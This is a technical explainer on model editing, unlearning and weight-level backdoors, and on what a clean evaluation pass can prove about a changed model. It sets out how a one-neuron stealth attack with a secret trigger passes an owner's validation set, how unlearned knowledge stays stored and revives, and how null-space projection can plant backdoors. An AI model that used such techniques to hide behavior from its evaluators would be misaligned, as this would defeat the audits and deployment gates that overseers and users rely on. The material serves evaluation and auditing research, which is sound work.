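# Weight changes that leave evaluation results intact: model editing, backdoors and unlearning

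## What a fixed set of tests can show about a changed model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it learned in training. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint, and it can be changed after training. A developer may overwrite some of the weights to correct an outdated fact (model editing) or to remove dangerous knowledge (unlearning). An attacker with access to the checkpoint may overwrite some of them to plant a backdoor, which is behavior the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

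Model editing, backdoors and unlearning all leave most of a model's behavior unchanged, which makes them hard to check. The usual check is an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of test inputs with a rule for scoring the model's outputs, such as a thousand multiple-choice biology questions with an answer key. Some suites feed a deployment gate, a rule that a model may be released or used only if it passes stated evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that frontier AI companies increasingly use outside evaluators' results to show governments that a model is safe enough to deploy. So it matters what a pass shows about a model whose weights have been changed.

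### Keys, matrices and edits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, which multiply them by matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that contain most of the model's weights. The vector that enters a matrix W is called its key, k, and the vector that comes out is v = Wk.

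*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats one of the matrices in each layer, W, as a memory that pairs keys with values. In an example from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the key encodes "the latest Olympic Game was held in" and the value encodes "Paris". To change the fact, an editor adds a second matrix Δ to W. The output for a key k becomes (W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk, so the output is unchanged for any key where Δk is zero.

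A small example shows how much a weight change can vary without affecting test results. Let W be the single row (2, 5, 1). The key (1, 0, 0) gives 2, which the editor wants to keep, and the key (0, 1, 0) gives 5, which the editor wants to change to 7. Adding any Δ of the form (0, 2, c) to W does both. The key (0, 0, 1), which the editor never considered, then gives 1 + c instead of 1, but tests on the first two keys return identical results for c = 0 and c = 1,000. Every choice of c also has the side effect of changing the result for (1, 1, 0), the sum of the first two keys, from 7 to 9.

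Real keys have thousands of entries, but the counting is the same. Each independent key that must keep its output uses up one degree of freedom in every row of Δ, and if there are fewer such keys than entries in a row, some freedom is left over. (AlphaEdit works by confining Δ to these leftover directions, the null space of the protected keys.)

### One problem with three uses

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write editing and unlearning as a single problem. Call the inputs on which the change is meant to alter the outputs the target inputs, and those on which the outputs must stay as they were the protected inputs. Write p(x) for the old model's distribution over outputs on input x, p′(x) for the new model's, and q(x) for the distribution the editor wants. With d as a measure of distance between distributions, the new weights must satisfy

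- d(p′(x), q(x)) ≤ η for every target input x,
- d(p′(x), p(x)) ≤ ε for every protected input x,

where η and ε are small tolerances. In editing, q favors the corrected fact. In unlearning, q is neutral and favors no answer. The unlearning method in *GROM* (2026) has the same form at the level of one matrix: the update leaves outputs on the retained keys nearly unchanged and shifts outputs on the keys to be forgotten by a prescribed amount.

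Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) describe an earlier, hostile version of the problem above in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They require the altered system to stay within ε of the original on the owner's validation set, and to differ from it by an amount the attacker chooses on one input the attacker has picked. Apart from the notation, this is the same problem with a single target input.

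An input that is neither target nor protected is untested, and neither condition applies to it. Editors usually add a penalty on the size of the weight change, which discourages large disturbances but guarantees nothing about any particular input. In practice, the model's outputs on untested inputs do change. Luo and colleagues applied an editing method and an unlearning method to models from a range of families, then asked about facts connected to the changed one. Editing tended to spread too far and alter related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning mostly did not spread far enough. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that both practices have to generalize beyond the examples at hand. For instance, someone who corrects the name of a capital city wants the new answer to appear for every paraphrase of the question. The outputs on some untested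 inputs should therefore change and others should not, but the two conditions do not specify which.

Even without tampering, a test score is not enough to single out one model. The experiments in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) produced several models that scored similarly on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data.

The three practices differ in who makes the change and who is supposed to find out. A developer who edits facts has no reason to conceal it, and preserves the model's behavior on other inputs to keep it useful. A developer who makes a model unlearn something usually wants others to know, because a regulator, or a person who asked for their data to be deleted, is meant to rely on the result. The attacker whom Tyukin and colleagues have in mind is a "mischievous, disgruntled, malevolent or corrupt" member of a software team, who preserves the model's behavior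 on the owner's test inputs so that the owner never finds out. If the attacker knows those inputs and can retrain much of the network, Tyukin and colleagues consider the attack simple to carry out, especially when the altered weights outnumber the tests. The toy case had the same surplus, with three adjustable numbers and two requirements.

A model can pass a fixed set of tests and still have either of two problems. Someone may have hidden a behavior that appears only on inputs the tests don't include. Or a developer may have removed a behavior only as far as the tests can measure, leaving what produced it in the model. Statistics can help with the first problem, but only to a limited extent.

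### What a clean pass proves

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of all inputs, and an evaluator draws N test inputs independently and at random from those same inputs. One test misses the behavior with probability 1 − p, and all N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were any higher, all N tests would miss the behavior less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees no failures can put p below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

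For N = 10,000 the bound is 0.03%, or about one input in 3,300. That is good assurance against a common fault and rather little against a rare one. A service that answers ten million requests a day could sit just under the bound and still give almost 3,000 bad answers daily. Kaur calculated how often a clean pass would occur at various true rates:

| True rate of the behavior | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
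|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column of percentages matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second matches the largest of the eight public suites that Kaur reviewed. Kaur views benchmarks fairly favorably. At a rate of one in 100, a clean pass on AdvBench is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the model's rate is one in 200 rather than one in 100 by almost 14. At a rate of one in 10,000, a clean pass provides almost no evidence.

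Independence is a real condition here, and test suites often violate it. Their authors tend to write prompts in families, many variants from one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle its siblings. Kaur applies the standard correction, which divides N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ the correlation within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand prompts then carry roughly the information of 2,900, and the bound loosens from 0.03% to about 0.1%. (Kaur treats this as a first approximation.)

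For agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, the number of deployment attempts that a test record can cover also depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones. Evaluators start the agent ten times from a prepared position before each milestone, and it fails every time. Suppose the chance of completing the whole task in deployment must stay below 1% at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, an analytic bound shows that this record covers 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers 10. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared positions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the audit does not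 test it.

The 3/N bound also rests on a transport assumption, that deployment inputs come from the same source as the tests. Without it, the bound does not hold at all. A suite written in English, for example, puts no limit on a fault confined to requests in Polish, and users who write in Polish may meet that fault every time. Kaur makes the general argument that faulty inputs can be almost absent from the tests and still make up almost all of what users send. To check whether this is a practical concern, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the suites were built to imitate attacks, and the comparison does not show that they are far from real ones. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle the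 point.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the score on the questions in the suite, while generalized accuracy is the expected score across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars and still apply only to questions like those in the suite.

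A chosen trigger defeats the bound in a different way. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 20 tokens, in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000. It is then one of 10^100 possible strings. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) remark in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 20-token strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. Ten thousand random strings would include the trigger with probability 10^−96. The evaluator's report that p is below 0.03% is correct but offers no protection, because p measures how often the trigger turns up by chance and the attacker can type it at any time.

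Evaluators can also search for bad behavior and adapt as they go, and a good search can provide much more evidence than random prompts. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur considers a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts without a bad response, when the behavior being tested for has a rate of one in a thousand. But to estimate the 90% figure, evaluators need a reference model known to have the fault. For a backdoor, the reference model's trigger must also be as hard to find as the unknown one, and it is difficult to see how anyone could confirm that. Che and colleagues make the more general point that the worst behavior a search finds is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do.

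### Hidden or removed

Even if a model passed a test on every possible input, that would not show whether unlearning had removed anything. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Forgetting by Rewriting* with a short construction. It starts with any model, such as one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and adds all the old model's internal features to its hidden layer, connected to the output with weights of zero. This doesn't change the model's output on any input, so it doesn't change any score computed from outputs. But a simple classifier that reads the hidden layer can recover whatever it could have recovered from the old model.

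The stored material has no effect until somebody trains the model further, but very little training can be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier, then tried to remove it knowing only 10% of the poisoned training images. Retraining without those images left the attack working 76–100% of the time, because most of the poison was still in the data. An edit to one layer cut that to 1.5–7.8%, which was much better judged by outputs. But the trigger was still stored in earlier layers, and the backdoor came back within one to ten training steps. In one version, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images was enough. The same step left a clean model's attack rate near zero, which suggests that it revived the old backdoor rather than teaching a new one. Similarly, Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods for language models within 16 steps of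 further training.

An evaluator's findings depend partly on their access to the model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) found that access to hidden layers was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. More queries and computing power helped more than hidden-layer access in measuring a gap in predictions between two groups.

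## AlphaEdit: correcting facts without disturbing a protected sample

In the previous section's toy edit, one number could take any value without changing the test results. AlphaEdit uses the same kind of freedom to correct facts, and Fang and colleagues prove that the outputs for a protected sample of facts stay exactly the same. The proof is short and easiest to follow if we start from MEMIT, the earlier method that AlphaEdit modifies.

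### The compromise in MEMIT

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get the key k, and multiplies k by a second matrix, W. It then adds the output, v = Wk, to the token's vector, which later layers use.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used this picture to build MEMIT, an editor that can change thousands of facts at once. They break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays sport" and "basketball". By disabling parts of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, they found that the feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 8 matter most for recalling such facts and that they act at the last token of the subject. To change Jordan's sport to baseball, MEMIT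 searches for a vector that makes the model predict "baseball" when placed at that token, whatever words come before the prompt. This gives the value that the subject's key should produce, and MEMIT then has to find weights that produce it.

Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the facts to change, and the columns of V₁ the values they should have. Let K₀ and V₀ be the same for facts to preserve, so that WK₀ = V₀. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimizes

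‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The left term is the error on the new facts and the right term is the disturbance to the old ones, which simplifies to ‖ΔK₀‖². Write R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap between the desired values and the current ones. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, and therefore

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

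The inverse shrinks the correction in directions where many protected keys lie. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate K₀K₀ᵀ from a sample of inputs. They multiply the estimate by a weight, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) compares MEMIT with ROME, the older single-fact editor from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT allows a small total error, which makes a formula for large batches possible. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J at once, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Problems arise when edits are made in sequence, because each round adds its own disturbance.

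### Projecting the change

AlphaEdit drops the penalty for disturbing old facts and restricts Δ so that there is nothing to penalize. Fang and colleagues take 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia and collect their keys as the columns of K₀. They then work with K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller, since it has only one row and one column for each entry of a key. Nothing is lost by this. For any vector u,

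uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖²,

which is the sum of the squared overlaps between u and each protected key. It is zero only if u is at right angles to all of them.

The next step is to decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each (taking u to have length 1) is the sum of squared overlaps above. Fang and colleagues keep the directions with eigenvalues near zero and make them the columns of a matrix Û. The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P leaves only the part of the key that lies in the free directions. If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, protected keys have no such part, so PK₀ = 0 and

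(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀ = V₀.

This holds for any Δ, however large. The editor can then minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the change small, and the last discourages it from undoing those edits. Setting the derivative to zero again gives the change that AlphaEdit adds to W:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. P depends only on the protected sample, so the editor computes it once and reuses it.

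As a small example, suppose W is the row (2, −1, 0.5) and the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which give outputs of 2 and −1. K₀K₀ᵀ is then diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0, so the only free direction is (0, 0, 1), and P keeps the third entry of a key and sets the others to zero. The target key (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 1.6, and the editor wants 4.0. The output has to rise by 2.4 and the key's third entry is 0.8, so the third weight has to rise by 2.4/0.8 = 3. The edited row is (2, −1, 3.5). The target key now gives 1.2 + 2.8 = 4.0, and the protected keys still give 2 and −1.

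For an untested key, (0.9, 0, 0.4), the edit changes the output from 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 to 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2.

(AlphaEdit's full formula is more cautious than this. The penalty on size would stop the change at (0, 0, 1.17), which takes the target only to 2.54. MEMIT's formula, on the other hand, gives exactly (0, 0, 3), because with a free direction available it can bring both of its error terms to zero. The projection makes a difference when the protected keys leave no direction completely free, and in real models they usually don't.)

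### The neighbors of an edited fact

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on three open models with 2,000 edits, made in rounds of 100. One test set, CounterFact, consists of deliberately false facts. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the original one. Generalization is the same share measured on paraphrased prompts. Specificity measures whether the model still prefers the original answers for related subjects (neighbors). For example, after an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should still prefer basketball for Kobe Bryant.

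| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT2-XL | unedited | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 |
| | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
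| | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |

AlphaEdit beats MEMIT on every measure here, and by a wide margin on Llama3-8B. It also lowers that model's specificity by almost 22 points, meaning the model now gets wrong about a quarter of the neighboring facts it used to get right.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers the keys in K₀ and combinations of them. A neighbor of an edited fact is usually not among 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, and its key can reach into the free directions just as the untested key did in the small example. The formula also shows how far it will move. After a single edit with target key k, the output for another key k′ shifts by

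R · (kᵀPk′) / (1 + kᵀPk).

Only the overlap between the two keys inside the free directions matters. Paraphrases of the edited prompt need a large overlap for the edit to generalize. Neighbors resemble the target by design, so they tend to have some overlap too, and the projector cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a neighbor.

A second limit is that the theorem covers only one matrix's output for one key. A prompt produces a key for every token, and AlphaEdit changes several layers (layers 4 to 8 in Llama3-8B). The model's answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the keys involved are protected. If one is not, the change in the matrix's output for that key can alter the keys in every later layer.

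The inputs in a test suite determine how much of this damage it detects. On ZsRE, a question-answering set whose specificity questions are unrelated to the edits, Llama3-8B's specificity score rose from 31.89 to 32.55, so by this measure the edits seem to have done no harm. Fang and colleagues also ran six general language tasks and found that AlphaEdit kept the original scores through 3,000 edits. An evaluator who used only ZsRE and these six tasks would have had no reason to suspect the loss among neighbors.

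### The reproduction

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code on the same three models and obtained nearly the same probability-based scores. For Llama3-8B on CounterFact, they report 99.25 for efficacy, 93.40 for generalization and 68.96 for specificity. But the edited models wrote incoherent text, and the score for consistency, which compares the text with a reference article, was 3.44, whereas Fang and colleagues had reported 32.40.

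Both results can be true of one model because efficacy depends only on the probabilities of the old and new objects, and a model can rank those correctly without being able to write a sentence. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that editing may be damaging text generation in ways the probability measures don't detect.

They also found a possible fault in the code. The function that generates text sets its context to the length of the shortest prompt in a batch, which may garble longer ones. This seems to matter a lot, because the unedited Llama3-8B scored just 3.55 on consistency in their runs, against 24.14 in the original paper, so most of the gap between the two sets of results existed before any editing. When they switched to a standard generator and ran the prompts one at a time, the unedited models' text improved, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. They could not determine how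 much of the collapse comes from the code and how much from AlphaEdit.

Evidence from a different test setup suggests that the collapse is not total. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, let the model answer freely, and had another language model judge the answers. The edited fact appeared in 74.9% of answers when the prompt had a question-and-answer format and in 50.5% when it did not, so the model was not producing only gibberish. However, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.3 to 32.9, so some of the damage to its writing was probably real.

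AlphaEdit also does not work well on every model. On Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy reached 99.80 and specificity fell by only four points. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45.25 and specificity fell from 86.08 to 55.24. Suresh and Hariharan trace this to a normalization step that rescales the feed-forward block's output, while AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the output reaches the token's vector unscaled. The edits had almost no effect on Phi-3, where efficacy rose from 46.35 to 48.85. They suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices may cause the code to select the wrong keys. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability in a test where one of them was right. That is odd for a model of its size and could mean that the test did not measure Phi-3 correctly even before editing.

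### Past 3,000 edits

The original experiments stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. Efficacy on CounterFact went as follows:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| GPT-J | 15.70 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.10 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |

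Efficacy on CounterFact compares two options, so random guessing would score 50. After 5,000 edits, all four models score at that level on efficacy and close to it on generalization and specificity.

GPT-J's recovery is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is genuine. Other experiments give some reason to doubt the dip rather than the recovery. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made their edits one at a time and used a stricter measure, which counts an edit only if the new object is the model's top prediction. With AlphaEdit, GPT-J still scored 95.9 after 5,000 edits and 82.6 after 10,000, but Llama3-8B's score fell to zero by 5,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) independently reports 66.78 for Llama3-8B at 10,000 edits, close to the 69.35 in the table. The breakdown of Llama3-8B therefore looks well supported, but the number of edits a model can take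 varies with the model and with how the edits are batched.

General abilities declined more slowly. In the runs by Suresh and Hariharan, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Scores on most of the general tasks began to fall between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 edits. They also ran XSTest, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The other three models started with lower scores and changed little after the first rounds.

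K₀ came from Wikipedia facts, so any protection it gave the model's refusals of dangerous requests was a side effect of overlapping keys. Someone who corrects facts in a deployed model this way, and checks only facts afterward, could weaken its refusals without finding out.

### Why the protection leaks

In practice, even the protected sample does not stay exactly the same. For an exact null space to be usable, some direction must be orthogonal to every protected key. According to *ManiEdit* (2026), keys in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B have 18,944 entries, and 100,000 facts are more than enough to span that many dimensions. Liu and colleagues note that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has no zero eigenvalues, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. In AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues get around this by treating every eigenvalue below 10⁻² as zero. This cutoff leaves usable directions because real keys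 lie mostly in fewer dimensions than they have entries, but it makes PK₀ small rather than zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) likewise describes the guarantee as holding only for an exact null space.

The cutoff does give a bound on the leak. Every direction that P keeps has an eigenvalue below 0.01, so

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖².

The combined disturbance to the sample is at most a tenth the size of the weight change. In the small example, suppose the protected sample had also included the key (0, 0, 0.05). Its squared length, 0.0025, is below the cutoff, so AlphaEdit would still treat the third direction as free. The edit would move that key's output from 0.025 to 0.175.

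One such leak hardly matters, but the bound grows with the total weight change, which grows over thousands of edits. Liu and colleagues measured the disturbance over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama3-8B and found that it kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. This was surprising because AlphaEdit is promoted mainly for preserving old facts. It had removed MEMIT's penalty for disturbing those facts on the assumption that its edits would not disturb them.

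Liu and colleagues' repair, BetaEdit, keeps the projection and restores the penalty. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes P every 1,000 edits. They prove that accounting for earlier edits reduces the total weight change, provided the edits do not conflict. By the bound above, a smaller change should reduce the leak. After 10,000 edits on Llama3-8B, BetaEdit had an efficacy of 73.2 under the strict measure, while AlphaEdit scored zero.

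BetaEdit still damaged neighbors. After 10,000 edits, specificity had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2 on Llama3-8B and from 14.0 to 3.8 on Qwen3-4B, measured on a stricter scale than the one in the earlier table. Over the second half of the same runs, MMLU fell only from 59.0 to 57.4 on Llama3-8B and from 60.9 to 59.2 on Qwen3-4B, so anyone checking only MMLU would have missed the damage.

BetaEdit also depends on each edit having its own subject. Liu and colleagues tested attaching edits to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even the version that accounts for earlier edits then had an efficacy of only 54.7 on Llama3-8B after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000 edits.

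Lyu and colleagues worked on a related problem they call null-space drift. AlphaEdit computes P once, from the original sample, so P does not exclude the directions that earlier edits have used. As edits accumulate, their keys fill more of the space that P leaves open, and new edits interfere with old ones. When Lyu and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B, making edits one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts had fallen by 53% after 2,000 edits.

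EvoEdit, a method by Lyu and colleagues, removes the directions an edit has used from P before the next edit begins. The same early facts then lost only 2%. At 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit reached an efficacy of 98.29 and a specificity of 63.91, compared with 66.78 and 51.79 for AlphaEdit. However, the free directions run out. In the small example, the first edit uses the only free direction, so P becomes zero and no second edit is possible. Real models have many more, and Lyu and colleagues slow the loss by ignoring very small overlaps. This brings back a small leak, but they prove a bound on the resulting error. ManiEdit uses a similar update for edits to longer passages of text, and going from 500 to 1,000 edits lowered its score by at most 2.31 points on a measure of overlap with the desired text.

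### Protecting the loss instead of the outputs

CrispEdit protects the model's loss on a reference set, which measures how badly the model predicts the text there, rather than keeping a layer's outputs fixed. Ikram and colleagues argue that keeping the outputs fixed is too strict, since many changes to a layer's output make no difference to how well the model performs.

If the original weights minimize that loss, a small weight change δ raises it by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. The loss rises steeply in some directions and is nearly flat in others, and CrispEdit changes the weights only along the nearly flat ones. Large models are not usually trained all the way to a minimum, so Ikram and colleagues measure the change with a Bregman divergence, which leaves out the loss's linear part. This replaces H with a closely related matrix, G.

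G is far too large to compute for a real model. For a single layer, Ikram and colleagues approximate it by combining two smaller matrices. One is the average of kkᵀ over the reference data, which is AlphaEdit's K₀K₀ᵀ up to scale. The other is built in the same way from gradients and measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each direction of the layer's output. The curvature of a weight change is a product of one eigenvalue from each matrix. It is low if the reference keys barely reach the change, which is AlphaEdit's condition, or if the keys do reach it but the predictions barely respond. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for one layer and the same reference data, every change that satisfies AlphaEdit's exact condition also satisfies theirs.

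The extra room helps a great deal on benchmarks. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 69.5 to 69.3 with CrispEdit and to 47.4 with AlphaEdit. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 73.5 before editing, 76.5 after CrispEdit and 37.5 after AlphaEdit. The edits took about three minutes with CrispEdit and almost six hours with AlphaEdit. These AlphaEdit scores are much worse than Fang and colleagues' own results at 3,000 edits. Ikram and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit has to loosen its cutoff so far to make the edits succeed that the directions it uses are no longer close to a null space.

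AlphaEdit still outperformed CrispEdit on some tests. On CounterFact, CrispEdit's edits took hold slightly more often with question-and-answer prompts (79.4% against 74.9%), but AlphaEdit's took hold more often without that format (50.5% against 38.4%). AlphaEdit also did better without the format on a third dataset, WikiBigEdit (73.9% against 28.4%). Both methods scored lower on CounterFact without the format, so some of their edits did not generalize beyond it.

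CrispEdit also gives evaluators weaker assurance than AlphaEdit does. AlphaEdit is designed to keep each protected output the same, whereas CrispEdit keeps an average loss about the same and allows more weight changes, including some that alter the layer's outputs on the reference data. Ikram and colleagues found that as few as 100 reference samples were enough to keep the benchmark scores high. That is convenient for an editor, but it also means that good scores on MMLU and GSM8K are fairly easy to keep, and neither benchmark covers the neighbors of edited facts.

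These methods work regardless of what the new value is. CounterFact's facts are false, and the methods insert them into models as readily as true ones. Developers use null-space projections for unlearning, and *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes using the same kind of projection to plant a backdoor.

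## One-neuron changes that a secret validation set does not reveal

AlphaEdit can hold a sample of facts in place because the editor has the sample. But in 2020, Tyukin and colleagues proved that keeping a model owner's tests secret does not necessarily stop an attacker from planting a backdoor that passes them. This holds even if the attacker changes only a single neuron (a unit that computes one weighted sum of the numbers entering its layer). Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, strengthened the theorem and tried the attack on image classifiers. Later work extended the idea to language models, where the same kind of change can also correct a mistake.

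### The owner's check

The owner has a validation set of at most M inputs, along with the outputs that the original model gave for them, and checks that the model still gives those outputs. This is stricter than checking accuracy, because a switch from one wrong answer to another would also show up. Write f(u) for the original model's output on input u and g(u) for the altered model's. The alteration is a successful ε-Δ stealth attack if there is a trigger u′, known to the attacker but not to the owner, such that

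- |f(u) − g(u)| ≤ ε for every u in the validation set,
- |f(u′) − g(u′)| ≥ Δ.

In practice ε is tiny and Δ is large enough to change the model's answer. If the added neuron is a ReLU, a common type, ε can be exactly zero. A ReLU outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is below a threshold, so the added neuron contributes nothing on most inputs. On those inputs the altered model's outputs are identical to the original's, so measuring them more precisely doesn't help the owner.

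The attacker has the model but none of the validation items. However, the theorem assumes that the attacker knows an upper limit on M and a radius R large enough to contain the validation items' keys at the altered layer. In the experiments, Tyukin and colleagues estimated R from 1% of the available images. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can find a real input whose key lies close to a chosen point. This isn't guaranteed for every network, but it caused no significant trouble in the experiments.

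### Empty space in many dimensions

The directions within 72.5 degrees of a given one form a cap on the surface of a sphere, and the proof depends on how quickly the cap's share of the sphere shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The cap covers 35% of the sphere in three dimensions, about 9% in 20, and less than 0.001% in 200. It shrinks because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√n, or 0.07 for n = 200. A direction inside the cap needs a cosine of at least 0.3, the cosine of 72.5 degrees, which is more than four times that typical value.

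The attacker draws the trigger's direction at random. The altered neuron responds only to keys that reach far enough in that direction, so each validation item can expose the attack only if the direction falls in a cap around the item's own key. If it misses all M caps, the owner sees no change. Because the randomness comes from the attacker, the guarantee holds for every validation set of that size, including one that an expert has chosen with great care. (If the attacker can find a trigger whose key lies outside the radius R, the attack always succeeds. The theorem deals with the harder case.)

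Let δ be the distance of the trigger's key from the center, as a fraction of R. Let γ, a number below 1, set the safety margin: the attack goes unnoticed if no validation key reaches more than γ times as far in the trigger's direction as the trigger does. Write s = γδ. If the trigger's key lies exactly in the direction drawn, the probability of going unnoticed is at least

1 − M · [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ(n/2 + ½))] · (1 − s²)^((n−1)/2) / s,

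where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The ratio of the two gammas is close to √(2/n).

Suppose s = 0.3 and n = 200. The power is then 0.91^99.5, or about 0.000084, and multiplying by the remaining factors gives 0.0000079. Each validation item adds at most this much to the chance of exposure. For 2,500 items the total is at most 0.02, so the attack has at least a 98% chance of going unnoticed.

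The bound falls to zero at about 126,000 items, which some owners could collect. With n = 1,000, it falls to zero only at about 7 × 10²¹ items, too many for anyone to collect.

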